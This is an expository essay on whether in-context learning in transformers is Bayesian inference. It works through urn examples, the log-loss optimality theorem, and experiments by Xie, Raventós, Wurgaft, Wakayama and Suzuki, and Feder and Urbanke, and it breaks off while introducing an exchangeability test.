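# Bayesian accounts of in-context learning: do they explain a model without a known mechanism?

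## What does it mean to say that in-context learning is Bayesian inference?

In-context learning is the ability of a trained language model to pick up a task from its prompt alone. For example, if a user types a few English words with their French translations and then one more English word, the model continues with the French translation of that word. The model's weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts, do not change. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, popularised the term and measured the ability in GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with an instruction and no examples, 68.0% with one example, and 71.2% with more (usually between 10 and 100).

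Brown and colleagues chose their terms to stay neutral on whether such a model learns a new task on the spot or recognises one it met in training. One influential answer is that the model behaves as if it were inferring a hidden task from the examples by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence. On this account, the examples are the evidence, and training has already supplied the candidate tasks and how common each is.

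A language model is pretrained to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. At each position in a huge body of text, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually follows. This procedure doesn't specify any tasks, and the model treats a prompt full of worked examples like any other text to continue.

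Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each position in the text. This vector is called the residual stream because each layer adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it. Attention heads bring information into a position from earlier ones, in amounts that depend on the content at both positions. MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network) transform the vector at each position separately. The model computes its probabilities for the next token from the vector after the last layer. It processes the examples in a prompt entirely through these parts.

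### Two urns

A toy case introduces the Bayesian vocabulary. Two urns contain red and blue balls; 80% of the balls are red in urn A and 20% in urn B. Someone tosses a fair coin to pick an urn, without letting an observer see which, and then draws balls from it one at a time, putting each one back. The observer sees the colour of each ball and must state, before every draw, a probability that the next one will be red.

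The urn is the latent task, the unobserved rule or source that generates the examples. The prior is the probability of each latent task before the observer sees any examples, here 0.5 for each urn. The posterior is the probability of each task after the observer sees the examples. The observer computes it by multiplying each urn's prior by its likelihood, the probability of the observed draws if they came from that urn, and rescaling the products so that they add up to one.

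Suppose the draws come out red, red, blue. Their likelihood is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 under urn A and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 under urn B. The priors are equal and cancel, so the posterior for A is 0.128 / (0.128 + 0.032) = 0.8. To forecast the next ball, the observer computes the posterior predictive probability of red, which is the average of the probability of red under each urn, weighted by that urn's posterior: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

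| Draws so far | Likelihood under A | Likelihood under B | Posterior for A | Forecast of red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| red | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| red, red | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| red, red, blue | 0.128 | 0.032 | 0.8 | 0.68 |

An observer who settled on A as the likelier urn would forecast 0.8. The posterior predictive is lower because it accounts for the remaining doubt about which urn is being used. The table also shows that the forecast depends only on how many more reds than blues have appeared, because each red ball multiplies the odds on A by four and each blue ball divides them by four.

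A Bayesian predictor is an ideal reference that outputs the posterior predictive for a stated prior and a stated set of tasks. For a language model, tasks such as "translate into French" and "translate into German" take the place of the urns, and worked examples take the place of the balls. The urn example supplies the possible urns and their prior probabilities, but nobody has a list of the tasks in a body of internet text or of their prior probabilities.

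### Why the best predictor is Bayesian

The connection between next-token prediction and Bayes' rule is a short theorem. Write c for the items so far (the context), x for the next item, p for the true probabilities in the training data and q for the predictor's forecasts. Log loss, the standard training objective for language models, charges the predictor −log q(x | c) for each item: little if the item that came had a high forecast probability, a lot if it had a low one. Averaged over everything that may follow the context c, the charge is

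−Σₓ p(x | c) log q(x | c) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q).

The first term, H(p), is the entropy of the next item. It measures how unpredictable the data are and does not depend on the predictor. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average extra charge for forecasting with q when the items follow p. It is never negative, and it is zero only where q equals p. The predictor with the lowest expected loss therefore forecasts p(x | c) after every context that can occur. If each training sequence comes from a latent task θ with prior p(θ), the ordinary rules of probability give

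p(x | c) = Σ_θ p(x | c, θ) p(θ | c),

and the right-hand side is the posterior predictive. That completes the proof. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, set out a version of it for networks that train on many tasks at once, and Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, who give a similar proof, describe the result as well known.

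Suppose the training data contain 10,000 sequences from each urn. About 1,280 of those from A begin red, red, blue, and about 320 of those from B. Of these 1,600 sequences, 1,024 + 64 = 1,088 continue with red, which is 68%. A predictor that had no information about the urns, and only recorded how often red follows red, red, blue, would therefore also forecast 0.68. Ortega and colleagues describe the training samples as implicitly filtered by Bayes' rule, meaning that the data already contain the average over tasks and the predictor only has to fit them. After these three draws, a forecast of 0.68 has the lowest expected loss, about 0.904 bits, compared with 0.962 bits for the observer who bets on urn A and forecasts 0.8, and 1 bit for a forecast of 0.5.

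Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, turned the theorem into a training method. They drew artificial datasets from a chosen prior, hid one label in each, and trained a transformer to predict it from the rest. For Gaussian processes, a family of priors over functions with a formula for the exact posterior predictive, the network's predictions were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. So a transformer can come very close to the optimum, at least when the experimenter chooses the prior and generates the data.

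The theorem does not show how close training brings any other network to the optimum. It describes the best predictor out of all possible ones, given unlimited data. Agarwal and colleagues note that this does not establish whether a particular architecture can represent or learn the optimal function. The objective is an average over the contexts that occur in training, so a network can predict badly in a very rare context and still have a total loss near the minimum. If a context never occurs in training, it does not affect the loss, and the network's output there depends on how it happens to generalise. Ortega and colleagues give the example of sequences longer than any in the training set.

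The theorem also doesn't determine how a network computes its forecasts, since two networks that reach identical forecasts in different ways have the same loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length treatment of deep learning theory, calls in-context learning "amortized" Bayesian inference, meaning that the model learns an inference rule once, during training, and then reuses it on each new prompt without looking up a stored prior and working through Bayes' formula. Müller and colleagues make a similar point about their own method, which produces the posterior predictive without constructing the posterior. Ortega and colleagues point out that training on the same task from different random starting points can produce networks with different internal states and transitions.

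I would not read too much into the latent task's appearance in the formula, either.

The optimal forecast is p(x | c), the probability that item x follows context c in the data. It can be written as a sum over tasks, but in the urn example a formula that uses only the number of surplus reds gives the same forecasts without referring to urns. For natural text, the theorist has to choose the latent task. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) lists among the main obstacles to making in-context learning more Bayesian that the latent variable is implicit and that researchers neither know what it is nor control it.

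### Hidden concepts in pretraining text

The theorem applies most directly to networks whose training sequences look like their test sequences. Prompts that string together unrelated examples work on language models, even though the web pages these models train on rarely look like that. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) studied this mismatch in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. In their survey, *The Mystery of In-Context Learning*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2023) credit them with the first Bayesian interpretation of in-context learning.

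Xie and colleagues start from the observation that documents are coherent. A biography tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, and a model that infers the type of document from its first sentences will predict the later ones better. They represent the type of document by a latent concept, which corresponds to the urn. Each concept fixes the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between unobserved states and emits a token from each. To generate a document, one draws a concept from the prior and runs its process, so the pretraining text as a whole is a mixture of hidden Markov models.

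A prompt such as "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was" consists of independent examples that share one concept. The step from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi" is improbable under every concept, and such steps could mislead the inference. Within an example, the tokens follow the prompt's concept, so on average they provide evidence against any rival concept. The strength of that evidence is the divergence between the two concepts' predictions, summed over the example's tokens. The misleading evidence at the boundary between examples has a fixed upper bound. If the sum exceeds this bound for every rival concept, a condition that Xie and colleagues call distinguishability, each rival's posterior weight shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate, and the most probable next token under the mixture becomes the correct one. The same happens with the urns, which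 have no boundary noise, where the odds on B fall by a factor of about 2.3 per ball over a long run of draws from A.

Longer examples contain more tokens and so more evidence, while the boundary noise stays the same. The theory therefore predicts that accuracy rises with both the length and the number of examples. Xie and colleagues prove, under further assumptions, that even when some rivals are too similar to rule out, the limiting error falls roughly in inverse proportion to example length.

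All of this assumes, as they openly state, that the language model fits the pretraining distribution exactly. The theorem is therefore about the distribution, and it applies to a real network only to the extent that the network matches that distribution. To test whether the result carries over to real networks, they built GINC, a small synthetic dataset of 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens, generated from five concepts. They trained transformers on it, along with LSTMs, an older design that processes text one token at a time and has a fixed-size memory. The prompts held up to 64 examples of 3 to 10 tokens each.

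Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in both designs. When Xie and colleagues pretrained a transformer on a single concept, extra examples did not improve accuracy. In-context learning also failed after pretraining on random transitions, which exposed the network to every pair of neighbouring tokens but gave the documents no shared concept. These two controls are the paper's best evidence that the mixture structure matters. In a third test, the network failed on prompts built from concepts outside the pretraining mixture.

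Some of the results fit the theory less neatly. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40%, and in some settings a prompt with no examples did better than one with a few. Xie and colleagues note that GPT-3 shows both effects and treat them as going beyond their theory. More oddly, two networks with similar losses on held-out pretraining documents differed by nearly 15 points in accuracy on prompts. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens and 64 examples of length 10, a 12-layer transformer reached 81.2% and an LSTM 95.8%, although the LSTM's loss was slightly worse (1.35 against 1.33). Xie and colleagues suggest that LSTMs may resemble hidden Markov models more. The log-loss theorem allows for such a gap because spliced-together prompts are rare in the pretraining distribution.

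GINC can also establish less because it measures accuracy, which is how often the network's most probable token is correct. A network could score well even if its probabilities were far from the posterior predictive. For example, an observer who gives red a probability of 0.8 and one who gives it 0.68 would both predict red and get the same score.

The early evidence for large models was indirect. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab describes in-context learning as "locating" a concept that the model acquired in pretraining. It cites experiments on 12 models in which replacing the correct answers in the examples with random ones hurt performance only slightly. On the Bayesian reading, the model can still identify the task from the format, the inputs and the range of possible answers. But Zhou and colleagues list later studies in which correct labels mattered a good deal, and the same blog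 post reports that GPT-3 learned an artificial task that was unlikely to have been in its training data (mapping sports to animals, and vegetables to sports). The post suggests that a concept may be a combination of several latent variables, so that familiar parts can form unfamiliar tasks. That may be right, though it also makes the set of candidate tasks harder to specify. Zhou and colleagues add that the theoretical work, including later work that relaxed Xie and colleagues' assumptions, draws its conclusions from simplified architectures and controlled synthetic settings.

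### Three claims under one name

"The model does Bayesian inference" can mean at least three things, and the urns help to keep them apart.

The matching claim is that the model's outputs agree with those of a Bayesian predictor. For example, after red, red, blue, both give red a probability of 0.68. This is a behavioural account, meaning that it describes how outputs depend on inputs and training, but not the model's internal parts.

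The representation claim is that something inside the network encodes the posterior (0.8 for urn A) and that the forecast depends on it. With two urns, the forecast is always 0.2 + 0.6 × the posterior for A, so any number inside the network that tracks the forecast also tracks the posterior. Finding such a number shows little until someone also shows that the network uses it.

The updating claim is that the network computes its posterior by revising an earlier one after each example, for instance by multiplying the odds on A by four after a red ball. This is a claim about mechanism, meaning the internal parts and the causal relations among them that produce a behaviour. A network could fit the representation claim but not the updating claim if it recounted all the balls at every position and converted the count into a posterior. A lookup table from surplus reds to forecasts would fit the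 matching claim without updating any probabilities.

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested separately whether small recurrent networks behave like Bayes-optimal agents and whether they represent tasks in a similar way. They used 14 tasks whose optimal solutions are known. To compare representations, they learned a map between the internal states of the two systems and checked whether it preserved the outputs. They describe the idea that such networks perform Bayesian updates "under the hood" as a structural claim of the theory, stronger than the claim that the networks behave optimally.

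Other papers mix claims about a model's outputs with claims about its internal process. *Universal priors* (2026) compares a pretrained transformer with an exact Bayesian estimator in cases small enough to compute, finds the two remarkably close, and concludes that the transformer "indeed performs approximate Bayesian inference". This follows if "performs" means only that the outputs agree, but the comparison does not establish what process inside the network produces them. Agarwal and colleagues say explicitly that their use of "Bayesian inference" concerns the input-output function, but they also treat a close match in predictive uncertainty as strong evidence for Bayesian computation. That is a claim about the internal process, and it needs the internal evidence that they go on to look for.

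The log-loss theorem gives a reason to expect the matching claim to hold approximately on the kind of data a network trained on, but no comparable reason to expect either of the other claims to hold. The GINC experiments don't give one either, because they examined only outputs, and LSTMs and transformers both learned from the prompts despite having very different internal machinery. How often the matching claim holds has to be tested directly. Suppose it does hold, and someone can work out a model's forecasts in advance from a prior and a list of tasks, without knowing the parts that produce them. How much does that person then know about the model?

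## How well do Bayesian models predict what a transformer does?

The matching claim is easiest to test when the Bayesian forecasts can be computed exactly, which in practice requires synthetic training data. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) did this with linear regression in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. In their experiment, a latent task is a list of eight weights, w. To make a sequence, they pick one task and use it to generate 16 pairs. Each pair consists of an input x, which is eight random numbers, and a target y, which is the weighted sum w·x plus some noise. The transformer has to predict each y from its x and the earlier pairs, without being given w.

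Their main variable was task diversity, the number of distinct tasks in the training mixture. Before training, they drew a fixed set of weight vectors from a Gaussian distribution, as many as 2²⁰ (about a million) in some runs, and built every training sequence from one of these vectors. Any other vector from the same Gaussian defines a new task of the same kind, so they could test a network both on its training tasks and on tasks it had not been trained on.

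Training minimised squared error instead of log loss, so the best forecast is the mean of the posterior predictive distribution, which depends on the prior. The memorizing predictor's prior covers only the training tasks. It averages their forecasts, weighting each task in proportion to exp(−E/2σ²), where E is the task's total squared error on the examples so far and σ² is the noise variance. The generalizing predictor's prior is the whole Gaussian. Averaging over its infinitely many tasks reduces to ridge regression, which fits the regression weights by least squares while pulling them towards zero. The memorizing predictor has the lowest possible average error on the training tasks, and ridge regression has the lowest on fresh tasks from the Gaussian.

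With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer's error closely followed the memorizing predictor's, and the transformer did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. The memorizing predictor does too, since a larger set of tasks covers more of the space, but the transformer needed far fewer tasks to get there. At 2¹⁵ (32,768) tasks, the transformer matched ridge regression on tasks outside its training set, while the memorizing predictor was still clearly worse.

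Raventós and colleagues then doubled and quadrupled the number of training sequences while keeping the tasks the same. Up to a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks, the extra training moved the network towards memorizing them, as expected. Above the threshold, it moved the network closer to ridge regression, even though the memorizing predictor would have achieved a lower training loss. A smaller network had a lower threshold, between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, which did not change when they trained it four times as long. They also tested a smoothed version of the memorizing predictor, which replaces each stored task with a narrow range of similar ones. The transformer still outperformed it on new tasks at intermediate task diversity, so imprecise memory alone does not explain the result.

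The "non-Bayesian" in the paper's title refers to the high-diversity networks, whose forecasts match a different prior from that of their own training data. The Bayesian formulas still succeeded at prediction, since the two reference predictors together describe a network's behaviour at both ends of the diversity scale without any parameter fitted to it. The experiment did not show why a network changes from matching one predictor to matching the other, or at what point in training this happens.

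### The same two predictors in three settings

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, tried to answer this question with a formula. They trained small transformers, with a residual stream of 64 numbers per position, in three settings. In each setting, they drew D tasks from a broader distribution and trained only on those.

| Setting | A task | Memorizing predictor | Generalizing predictor |
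|---|---|---|---|
| Balls and urns | An urn with its own mix of 8 to 16 ball types | Averages the mixes of the D training urns, weighted by how well each fits the draws so far | Counts each type in the draws, adds one to every count, and rescales |
| Linear regression | A weight vector | Averages the D training vectors, weighted by how well each fits the examples | Ridge regression |
| Classification | An item (a point in space) with a label of 0 or 1 | Compares the query with the D training items and uses their labels | Compares the query with the items in the prompt and uses their labels |

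In classification, a prompt contains many labelled items, and the query is a noisy copy of one of them. The memorizing predictor does not use the labelled items here, so it is a strategy for in-context learning only in a loose sense.

In the two-urn game, the observer who forecasts 0.68 after red, red, blue is the memorizing predictor for D = 2. The generalizing predictor starts out treating every proportion of red as equally likely, so after the same draws it forecasts (2 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 0.6.

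Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far a network's forecasts were from those of the generalizing predictor and the memorizing predictor, then combined the two distances into a relative distance. It is 0 when the network's forecasts match the generalizing predictor's and 1 when they match the memorizing predictor's. The team computed this relative distance at many points in training for task diversities from 4 to 4,096, and plotted the results on a map of training time against diversity.

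The maps from all three settings have the same broad layout. After a fixed amount of training, networks trained on few tasks behave like the memorizing predictor, and networks trained on many tasks behave like the generalizing one. At intermediate task diversity, a single network starts close to the generalizing predictor and later drifts to the memorizing one, losing its ability to handle new tasks. Other researchers had already reported this loss, known as transient generalization, mainly in classification.

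Wurgaft and colleagues model the network's forecast as a weighted average of the two:

forecast = P(M) × M's forecast + P(G) × G's forecast,

where M is the memorizing predictor, G the generalizing one, and the weights add up to one. If P(M) were 0.75 in the urn example, the forecast would be 0.75 × 0.68 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.66. The weights depend on how long the network has trained and on how many tasks, but not on the prompt. There are thus two levels of inference in the model. Each predictor infers a task from the prompt, and training as a whole acts like an inference about which predictor to use.

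### Deriving the weights

Wurgaft and colleagues take their approach from rational analysis, a method in cognitive science that explains behaviour as the best response to an environment given limited resources. They ask what weights a Bayesian learner would give M and G if it learned from data as slowly as a neural network does and preferred simple solutions.

For either predictor Q, Bayes' rule gives

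log P(Q | data) = log P(data | Q) + log P(Q) + constant.

The first term on the right is the evidence from training. If Q's average log loss per training step is L_Q, n steps of evidence contribute −n·L_Q.

The second term is the prior, which expresses the preference for simplicity. Wurgaft and colleagues set P(Q) proportional to 2 to the power −K(Q)^β, where K(Q) is the Kolmogorov complexity of Q, the length in bits of the shortest program that carries it out. They include the exponent β because a transformer may penalize long programs less than a computer would. The natural logarithm of this prior is −K(Q)^β · ln 2, plus a constant.

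Subtracting the expression for G from the one for M removes the constants and leaves the log-odds in favour of memorizing:

η = n(L_G − L_M) − ln 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β).

An ideal learner would get full value from all N training steps, so n would equal N. Networks learn less efficiently. Their loss typically falls towards a floor along a power law, with the excess at step i roughly A/i^α for some constants A and α. Wurgaft and colleagues add up this excess over the N steps, which gives a total proportional to N^(1−α), and divide by the predictor's average loss to convert it into a number of ideal steps. The result is n = γN^(1−α), and the formula becomes

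η(N, D) = γN^(1−α) ΔL(D) − ΔK(D)^β.

ΔL(D) is L_G − L_M, the amount by which memorizing lowers loss on the training tasks. It is almost always positive, and it shrinks as the number of tasks grows and the two predictors' forecasts become similar. ΔK(D)^β is shorthand for the whole complexity term, which is a difference of two powers. It grows with D because a program for the memorizing predictor has to contain a table of all D tasks, whereas ridge regression takes the same few lines of code for any D. α controls how quickly the value of further training declines. With α = 0.5, four times the training gives twice the evidence. A lower β means a weaker penalty on complexity, and γ sets the scale of the evidence.

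The weight on M is then 1 / (1 + e^(−η)). At η = 0 the two predictors have equal weight, and at η = 1.1 the weight on M is about 0.75.

Early in training, N is small, so the complexity term dominates and the simpler generalizing predictor gets most of the weight. As N grows, the loss term begins to dominate and the weight shifts to the memorizing predictor, M. This shift is almost immediate when there are few tasks, but takes much longer as the number of tasks increases. The same expression therefore covers both the effect of task diversity and the fading of generalization.

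The conversion to ideal steps is the least rigorous part of the derivation. γ includes the predictor's average loss, which differs between M and G and changes with D, yet the fit treats γ as a constant. Wurgaft and colleagues also assume the power law and the preference for simplicity, which are general observations about neural networks. The formula is therefore best judged by how well it fits.

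### What the fit establishes

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only three of the formula's quantities, α, β and γ, to the transformer, choosing values that brought the formula's predictions as close as possible to the transformer's. The other quantities do not depend on the transformer. M and G follow from the list of tasks, and ΔL comes from running both predictors on training sequences. Kolmogorov complexity cannot be computed exactly, so they estimated it by compressing each predictor's code and data with four standard programs and using the size of the smallest file.

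Each map covers 11 training runs, one per level of task diversity, with checkpoints during training. Many maps have over 900 combinations of training time and diversity. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the three numbers on 80% of the combinations in each map and tested the fit on the other 20%. They did this for 72 maps, which differed in setting, prompt length, task dimension and the width of the MLP layers.

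Across the maps, the forecasts had a mean R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.97 in linear regression. Mean agreement with the transformer was 0.92 in classification, and the mean rank correlation was 0.97 in balls and urns. The weight on M correlated with the measured relative distance at 0.98 or 0.99 in every setting. This last result is not fully independent of the others, because although Wurgaft and colleagues did not fit the relative distances, they calculated them from the same forecasts they fitted.

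The formula fits remarkably well for one with only three adjustable numbers. A similar earlier method sets the mixing weight separately for every combination, so it needs hundreds of parameters per map and can't make predictions for combinations it wasn't fitted to. When Wurgaft and colleagues removed any of the three numbers, the fit got worse. Without α, the formula predicts that networks memorize much faster than they do, and without β, it penalizes complexity far too heavily.

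The held-out combinations come from the same grid as the fitted ones, though, so they show only that the formula can fill in missing training times and diversities for a given type of network in a given setting. Each map has its own values of α, β and γ, and the results don't show that these carry over to another setting. The rank correlation is also a lenient measure, because it depends on the order of the forecasts and ignores how far apart they are. Some of the accuracy comes from M and G themselves, which already describe the network well over most of a map, and the formula adds a prediction of where the network shifts from one to the other.

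In three of the classification maps, the formula failed to predict the networks' tendency to memorize when there were few tasks, because the two predictors had compressed to nearly the same size. Wurgaft and colleagues corrected this by multiplying the generalizing predictor's code size by five in those maps, a change they report openly. The multiplier is in effect a fourth adjustable number, set by hand after they saw the mismatch.

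They also leave out the start of training. An untrained network resembles neither predictor, but the formula would already give most of the weight to the generalizing one. In regression, for instance, a network may begin by predicting the average target for every input. The formula applies only once some mixture of M and G describes the network reasonably well, and Wurgaft and colleagues used a rule of thumb to decide when that point is reached.

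### How long generalization lasts

A better test is whether the formula gets something right that nobody had looked for. Setting η to zero and solving for N gives the training time at which the network is halfway between the two predictors:

N* = [ΔK(D)^β / (γΔL(D))]^(1/(1−α)).

The formula predicts that the lifetime of generalization grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks, because more tasks make the numerator larger and the denominator smaller, and the exponent is greater than one. If α were 0.5, for example, doubling the fraction in the brackets would quadruple the time.

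Wurgaft and colleagues tested this with balls and urns. For up to 128 urns, 100,000 training steps were enough, but they trained for 2 million steps with 256 urns and 10 million with 512. As predicted, the time to the halfway point grew faster than linearly. It followed the predicted curve until the last two points, where the networks memorized more slowly than predicted. In the same setting, two other predictions also held. The relative distance rose along an S-shaped curve when plotted against N^(1−α), and it changed fastest near the boundary where η is zero.

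These long runs used a learning rate that declined during training. With a constant rate, many networks levelled off before they fully matched the memorizing predictor, although under the formula they should eventually match it. A declining rate helped, but not reliably. In one regression experiment, it worked when the learning rate warmed up over 500 steps and failed when the warmup took 5,000. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions do not account for this.

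Wurgaft and colleagues' formula also conflicts with Raventós and colleagues' conclusion that, above the threshold, further training only brings a network closer to ridge regression. If η keeps growing with N, every network should eventually memorize, however many tasks it trains on. Wurgaft and colleagues looked at regression networks with 256 and 512 tasks, which continued to generalize throughout 100,000 steps. The networks did get closer to ridge regression, as Raventós and colleagues had found, but their distance to the memorizing predictor shrank faster, so in relative terms they were already drifting towards memorization.

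Wurgaft and colleagues call this a refutation, which seems too strong. Raventós and colleagues measured the absolute distance to ridge regression, and in these runs it was still falling. Settling the matter would require training a high-diversity regression network until that distance began to rise, which neither group did. The 256-urn and 512-urn runs favour Wurgaft and colleagues, since sustained training produced the crossover in both. But their formula implies that N* can become practically infinite once the two predictors make nearly the same forecasts. For a network trained on tens of thousands of tasks, the two accounts may well predict the same behaviour over any practical training run.

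Raventós and colleagues found that, in their smaller networks, the training step at which a network comes closest to ridge regression grows sublinearly, as the 0.47th power of the number of tasks. This doesn't contradict the result for N*, because N* is a later point in training, when the network is halfway to the memorizing predictor.

Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their account. Two predictors are enough in the settings they chose, but earlier work on sequences from Markov chains, in which each symbol depends on the one before, needed four. They tested the formula's forecasts only on sequences from the training tasks, so the good fit is little evidence of how well it predicts responses to new tasks. They consider the link between compressed file size and what is hard for a transformer to implement a crucial weakness. The account also does not explain how a network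 carries out the weighting, although they take its predictive power as support for its faithfulness.

### Measuring the remaining gap

Two more recent papers ask how far a transformer's forecasts are from the Bayesian optimum, and what reduces the distance. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, start from a standard identity for squared error:

expected error = Bayes gap + posterior variance.

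The Bayes gap is the average squared difference between the network's prediction and the Bayesian prediction, and better training can reduce it. The posterior variance, which is the uncertainty about the task that remains after the examples, is the same for every network, and only more examples in the prompt can lower it.

The paper proves an upper bound on the gap for a simplified transformer whose attention averages all the examples equally. The bound falls with more and longer training prompts. The "provably" in the title depends on the assumptions that training finds the best-fitting weights and that small changes in the examples move the Bayesian forecast only slightly. A second theorem limits how much the gap can change when the test inputs come from a different distribution than the training inputs.

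Wakayama and Suzuki also measured the gap in a network with the GPT-2 architecture, trained on a mixture of linear and non-linear regression tasks. The gap generally shrank with more training prompts and longer ones. A curve based on both quantities explained 91% of the variation in the gap, compared with 3% for the number of prompts alone and 2% for their length alone. With enough training, the network's error closely tracked that of the exact Bayesian predictor. After a few examples, the network's error came close to that of a predictor given the task type in advance. Wakayama and Suzuki treat the curve as support for the general trend in their bound but make no claim for its exact exponents.

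The most demanding predictions are in *Learning Source Structure* by Feder and Urbanke (2026). They drew a new source for every training sequence, so a network could learn only what the sources have in common. Their reference predictor is given the family of sources and the prior, but not the particular source that generated a sequence.

Their simplest case is the two-urn game played with coins that land heads with probability 0.2 or 0.8. They trained one network on these coins and another on coins with any bias from 0 to 1, then tested both on the 0.2 and 0.8 coins. Over 256 predictions, the first network, which had the right prior, had a total loss 2.293 bits lower than the second. The difference between the two exact Bayesian predictors was 2.290 bits, which agrees with the networks' result to well within measurement error.

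The gaps were larger for harder sources. In one family, each of 16 symbols stands for a pair of hidden values that evolve independently, and the code linking symbols to pairs changes with every sequence. After 1,024 symbols, two-layer networks lost 0.143 and 0.134 bits per symbol more than a predictor given the source, slightly worse than the 0.124 bits of a Bayesian predictor that does not model the pairs. Eight-layer networks with more training reached 0.040 bits, against 0.038 for the reference predictor. A network can thus be close to Bayesian for a simpler family than the one it was trained on, and detecting this requires comparing it with both predictors.

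Feder and Urbanke then tested trained networks in situations where they could calculate the Bayesian response beforehand. In the first, the network had learned a fixed code for pairs, and they scrambled the symbols so that the code no longer fitted. A Bayesian predictor that keeps to the old code never fully recovers, however long the sequence. In the harder version, its theoretical permanent loss was 2.237 bits per symbol. After 1,024 symbols, the Bayesian predictor's loss was 2.299 bits and the transformer's was 2.309. This is stronger evidence than a good score on familiar data, because the transformer went wrong by almost exactly the predicted amount. The match was looser earlier in the sequence. After 32 symbols, a two-layer network was 0.209 bits from the Bayesian value, and four-layer networks were 0.062 bits away.

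In the second test, the rules for one or both halves of the pair changed partway through a sequence. The Bayesian analysis implies that two changes increase prediction loss by exactly twice as much as one. That predicted an increase of 0.345 bits for two changes, and the measured increase was 0.350 bits. Feder and Urbanke note that any predictor that treats the halves separately and alike would show the same doubling, so this result is weaker evidence for Bayesian prediction in particular.

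The other two tests stayed within the training family. When a symbol appeared for the first time, eight-layer networks used what had followed other symbols and came within 0.015 bits of the Bayesian predictor. Networks trained on a family in which other symbols carry no such information predicted almost uniformly, as they should. The last test measured how much a network's predictions improve when it uses the order of the symbols, for example by repeating whatever followed a symbol last time. In one source, the gain after 64 symbols was 0.263 bits for the transformer and 0.262 for the Bayesian predictor. Where order carried no information, relying on it made both predict worse.

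All of this evidence comes from artificial sources with at most 64 symbols and networks with at most 26 million parameters. Feder and Urbanke say that agreement in loss does not establish that a network computes a posterior. Every sequence came from a new source, so their networks had no fixed list of tasks to memorize. Feder and Urbanke expect the match with their reference predictor to break down when the training data are not fresh draws from a stable family, and cite the regression experiment of Raventós and colleagues as an example. Nobody can yet compute either the memorizing or the generalizing predictor for a language model, whose training text comes with no list of tasks.

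## What evidence could show that a model is not Bayesian?

If the prior is left open, almost any behaviour counts as Bayesian. For example, the observer in the two-urn game who bets on the likelier urn forecasts red with probability 0.8 when reds lead, 0.2 when blues lead and 0.5 when they are level. Over the draws red, red, blue, the forecasts run 0.5, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, and they exceed the Bayesian predictor's after every draw. A defender can explain this apparent violation of Bayes' rule by proposing a different prior, with probability 5/8 on urn A and 3/8 on an urn containing no red balls. The opening forecast is then 5/8 × 0.8 = 0.5, and the first red ball rules out the second urn, so the forecast is 0.8 from then on, exactly matching the observer's.

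Bayesian models of human thought face the same complaint, but it applies more strongly to language models because a latent task can be any source of sequences. Multiplying a model's successive forecasts together gives a probability for every possible sequence, and those probabilities define a source. A Bayesian predictor that considers only this source makes exactly the same forecasts as the model. The claim that some prior over some set of tasks reproduces a model's outputs is therefore true of every language model, including one with random weights, and no experiment can refute it.

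### A dispute over a name

The regression experiments led to a disagreement of this kind about networks that were trained on many tasks and came to forecast like ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues call these networks non-Bayesian because their forecasts are not optimal for the training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues respond that researchers should instead ask under what assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian. In their view, a learner that prefers simple predictors could reasonably settle on ridge regression.

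Raventós and colleagues fix the prior from the training data before examining the network, so a network can fail their test for being Bayesian, and at high task diversity it did. However, this means they call a network "non-Bayesian" when its predictions match ridge regression, a textbook Bayesian formula. Their definition also excludes influences other than the data. In the same experiments, a stronger penalty on large weights lowered the number of tasks at which networks switched to ridge regression, and adding layers raised it. Any prior that describes such a network therefore depends partly on how the network was built and trained.

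Wurgaft and colleagues can account for both kinds of network, but their prior can't be determined from the training data alone, because they estimate β, the exponent in their complexity penalty, by fitting the networks' outputs. β fell roughly exponentially as the MLP layers got wider, which they interpret as larger networks penalizing complexity less. If that curve correctly predicted β for a width nobody had yet trained, it would remove some of the freedom to set β after seeing the outputs.

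Their version can still be refuted, because its predictions for held-out combinations and longer training runs could have failed. If they had added a new constraint to explain each deviation, such as the effect of the learning rate, the account would have become as irrefutable and uninformative as the claim that some prior always fits. The two groups mostly agree about what the networks predict, so I would treat the name as a convention. It matters more whether someone stated the prior, or the rule for deriving it, before looking at the outputs being tested.

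### A test that needs no prior

Nobody can state a language model's prior, but restricting the latent tasks also lets the Bayesian claim rule out some behavior. Suppose that every latent task produces independent draws from a fixed distribution. Any reordering of a sequence then has the same probability as the original, a property statisticians call exchangeability.

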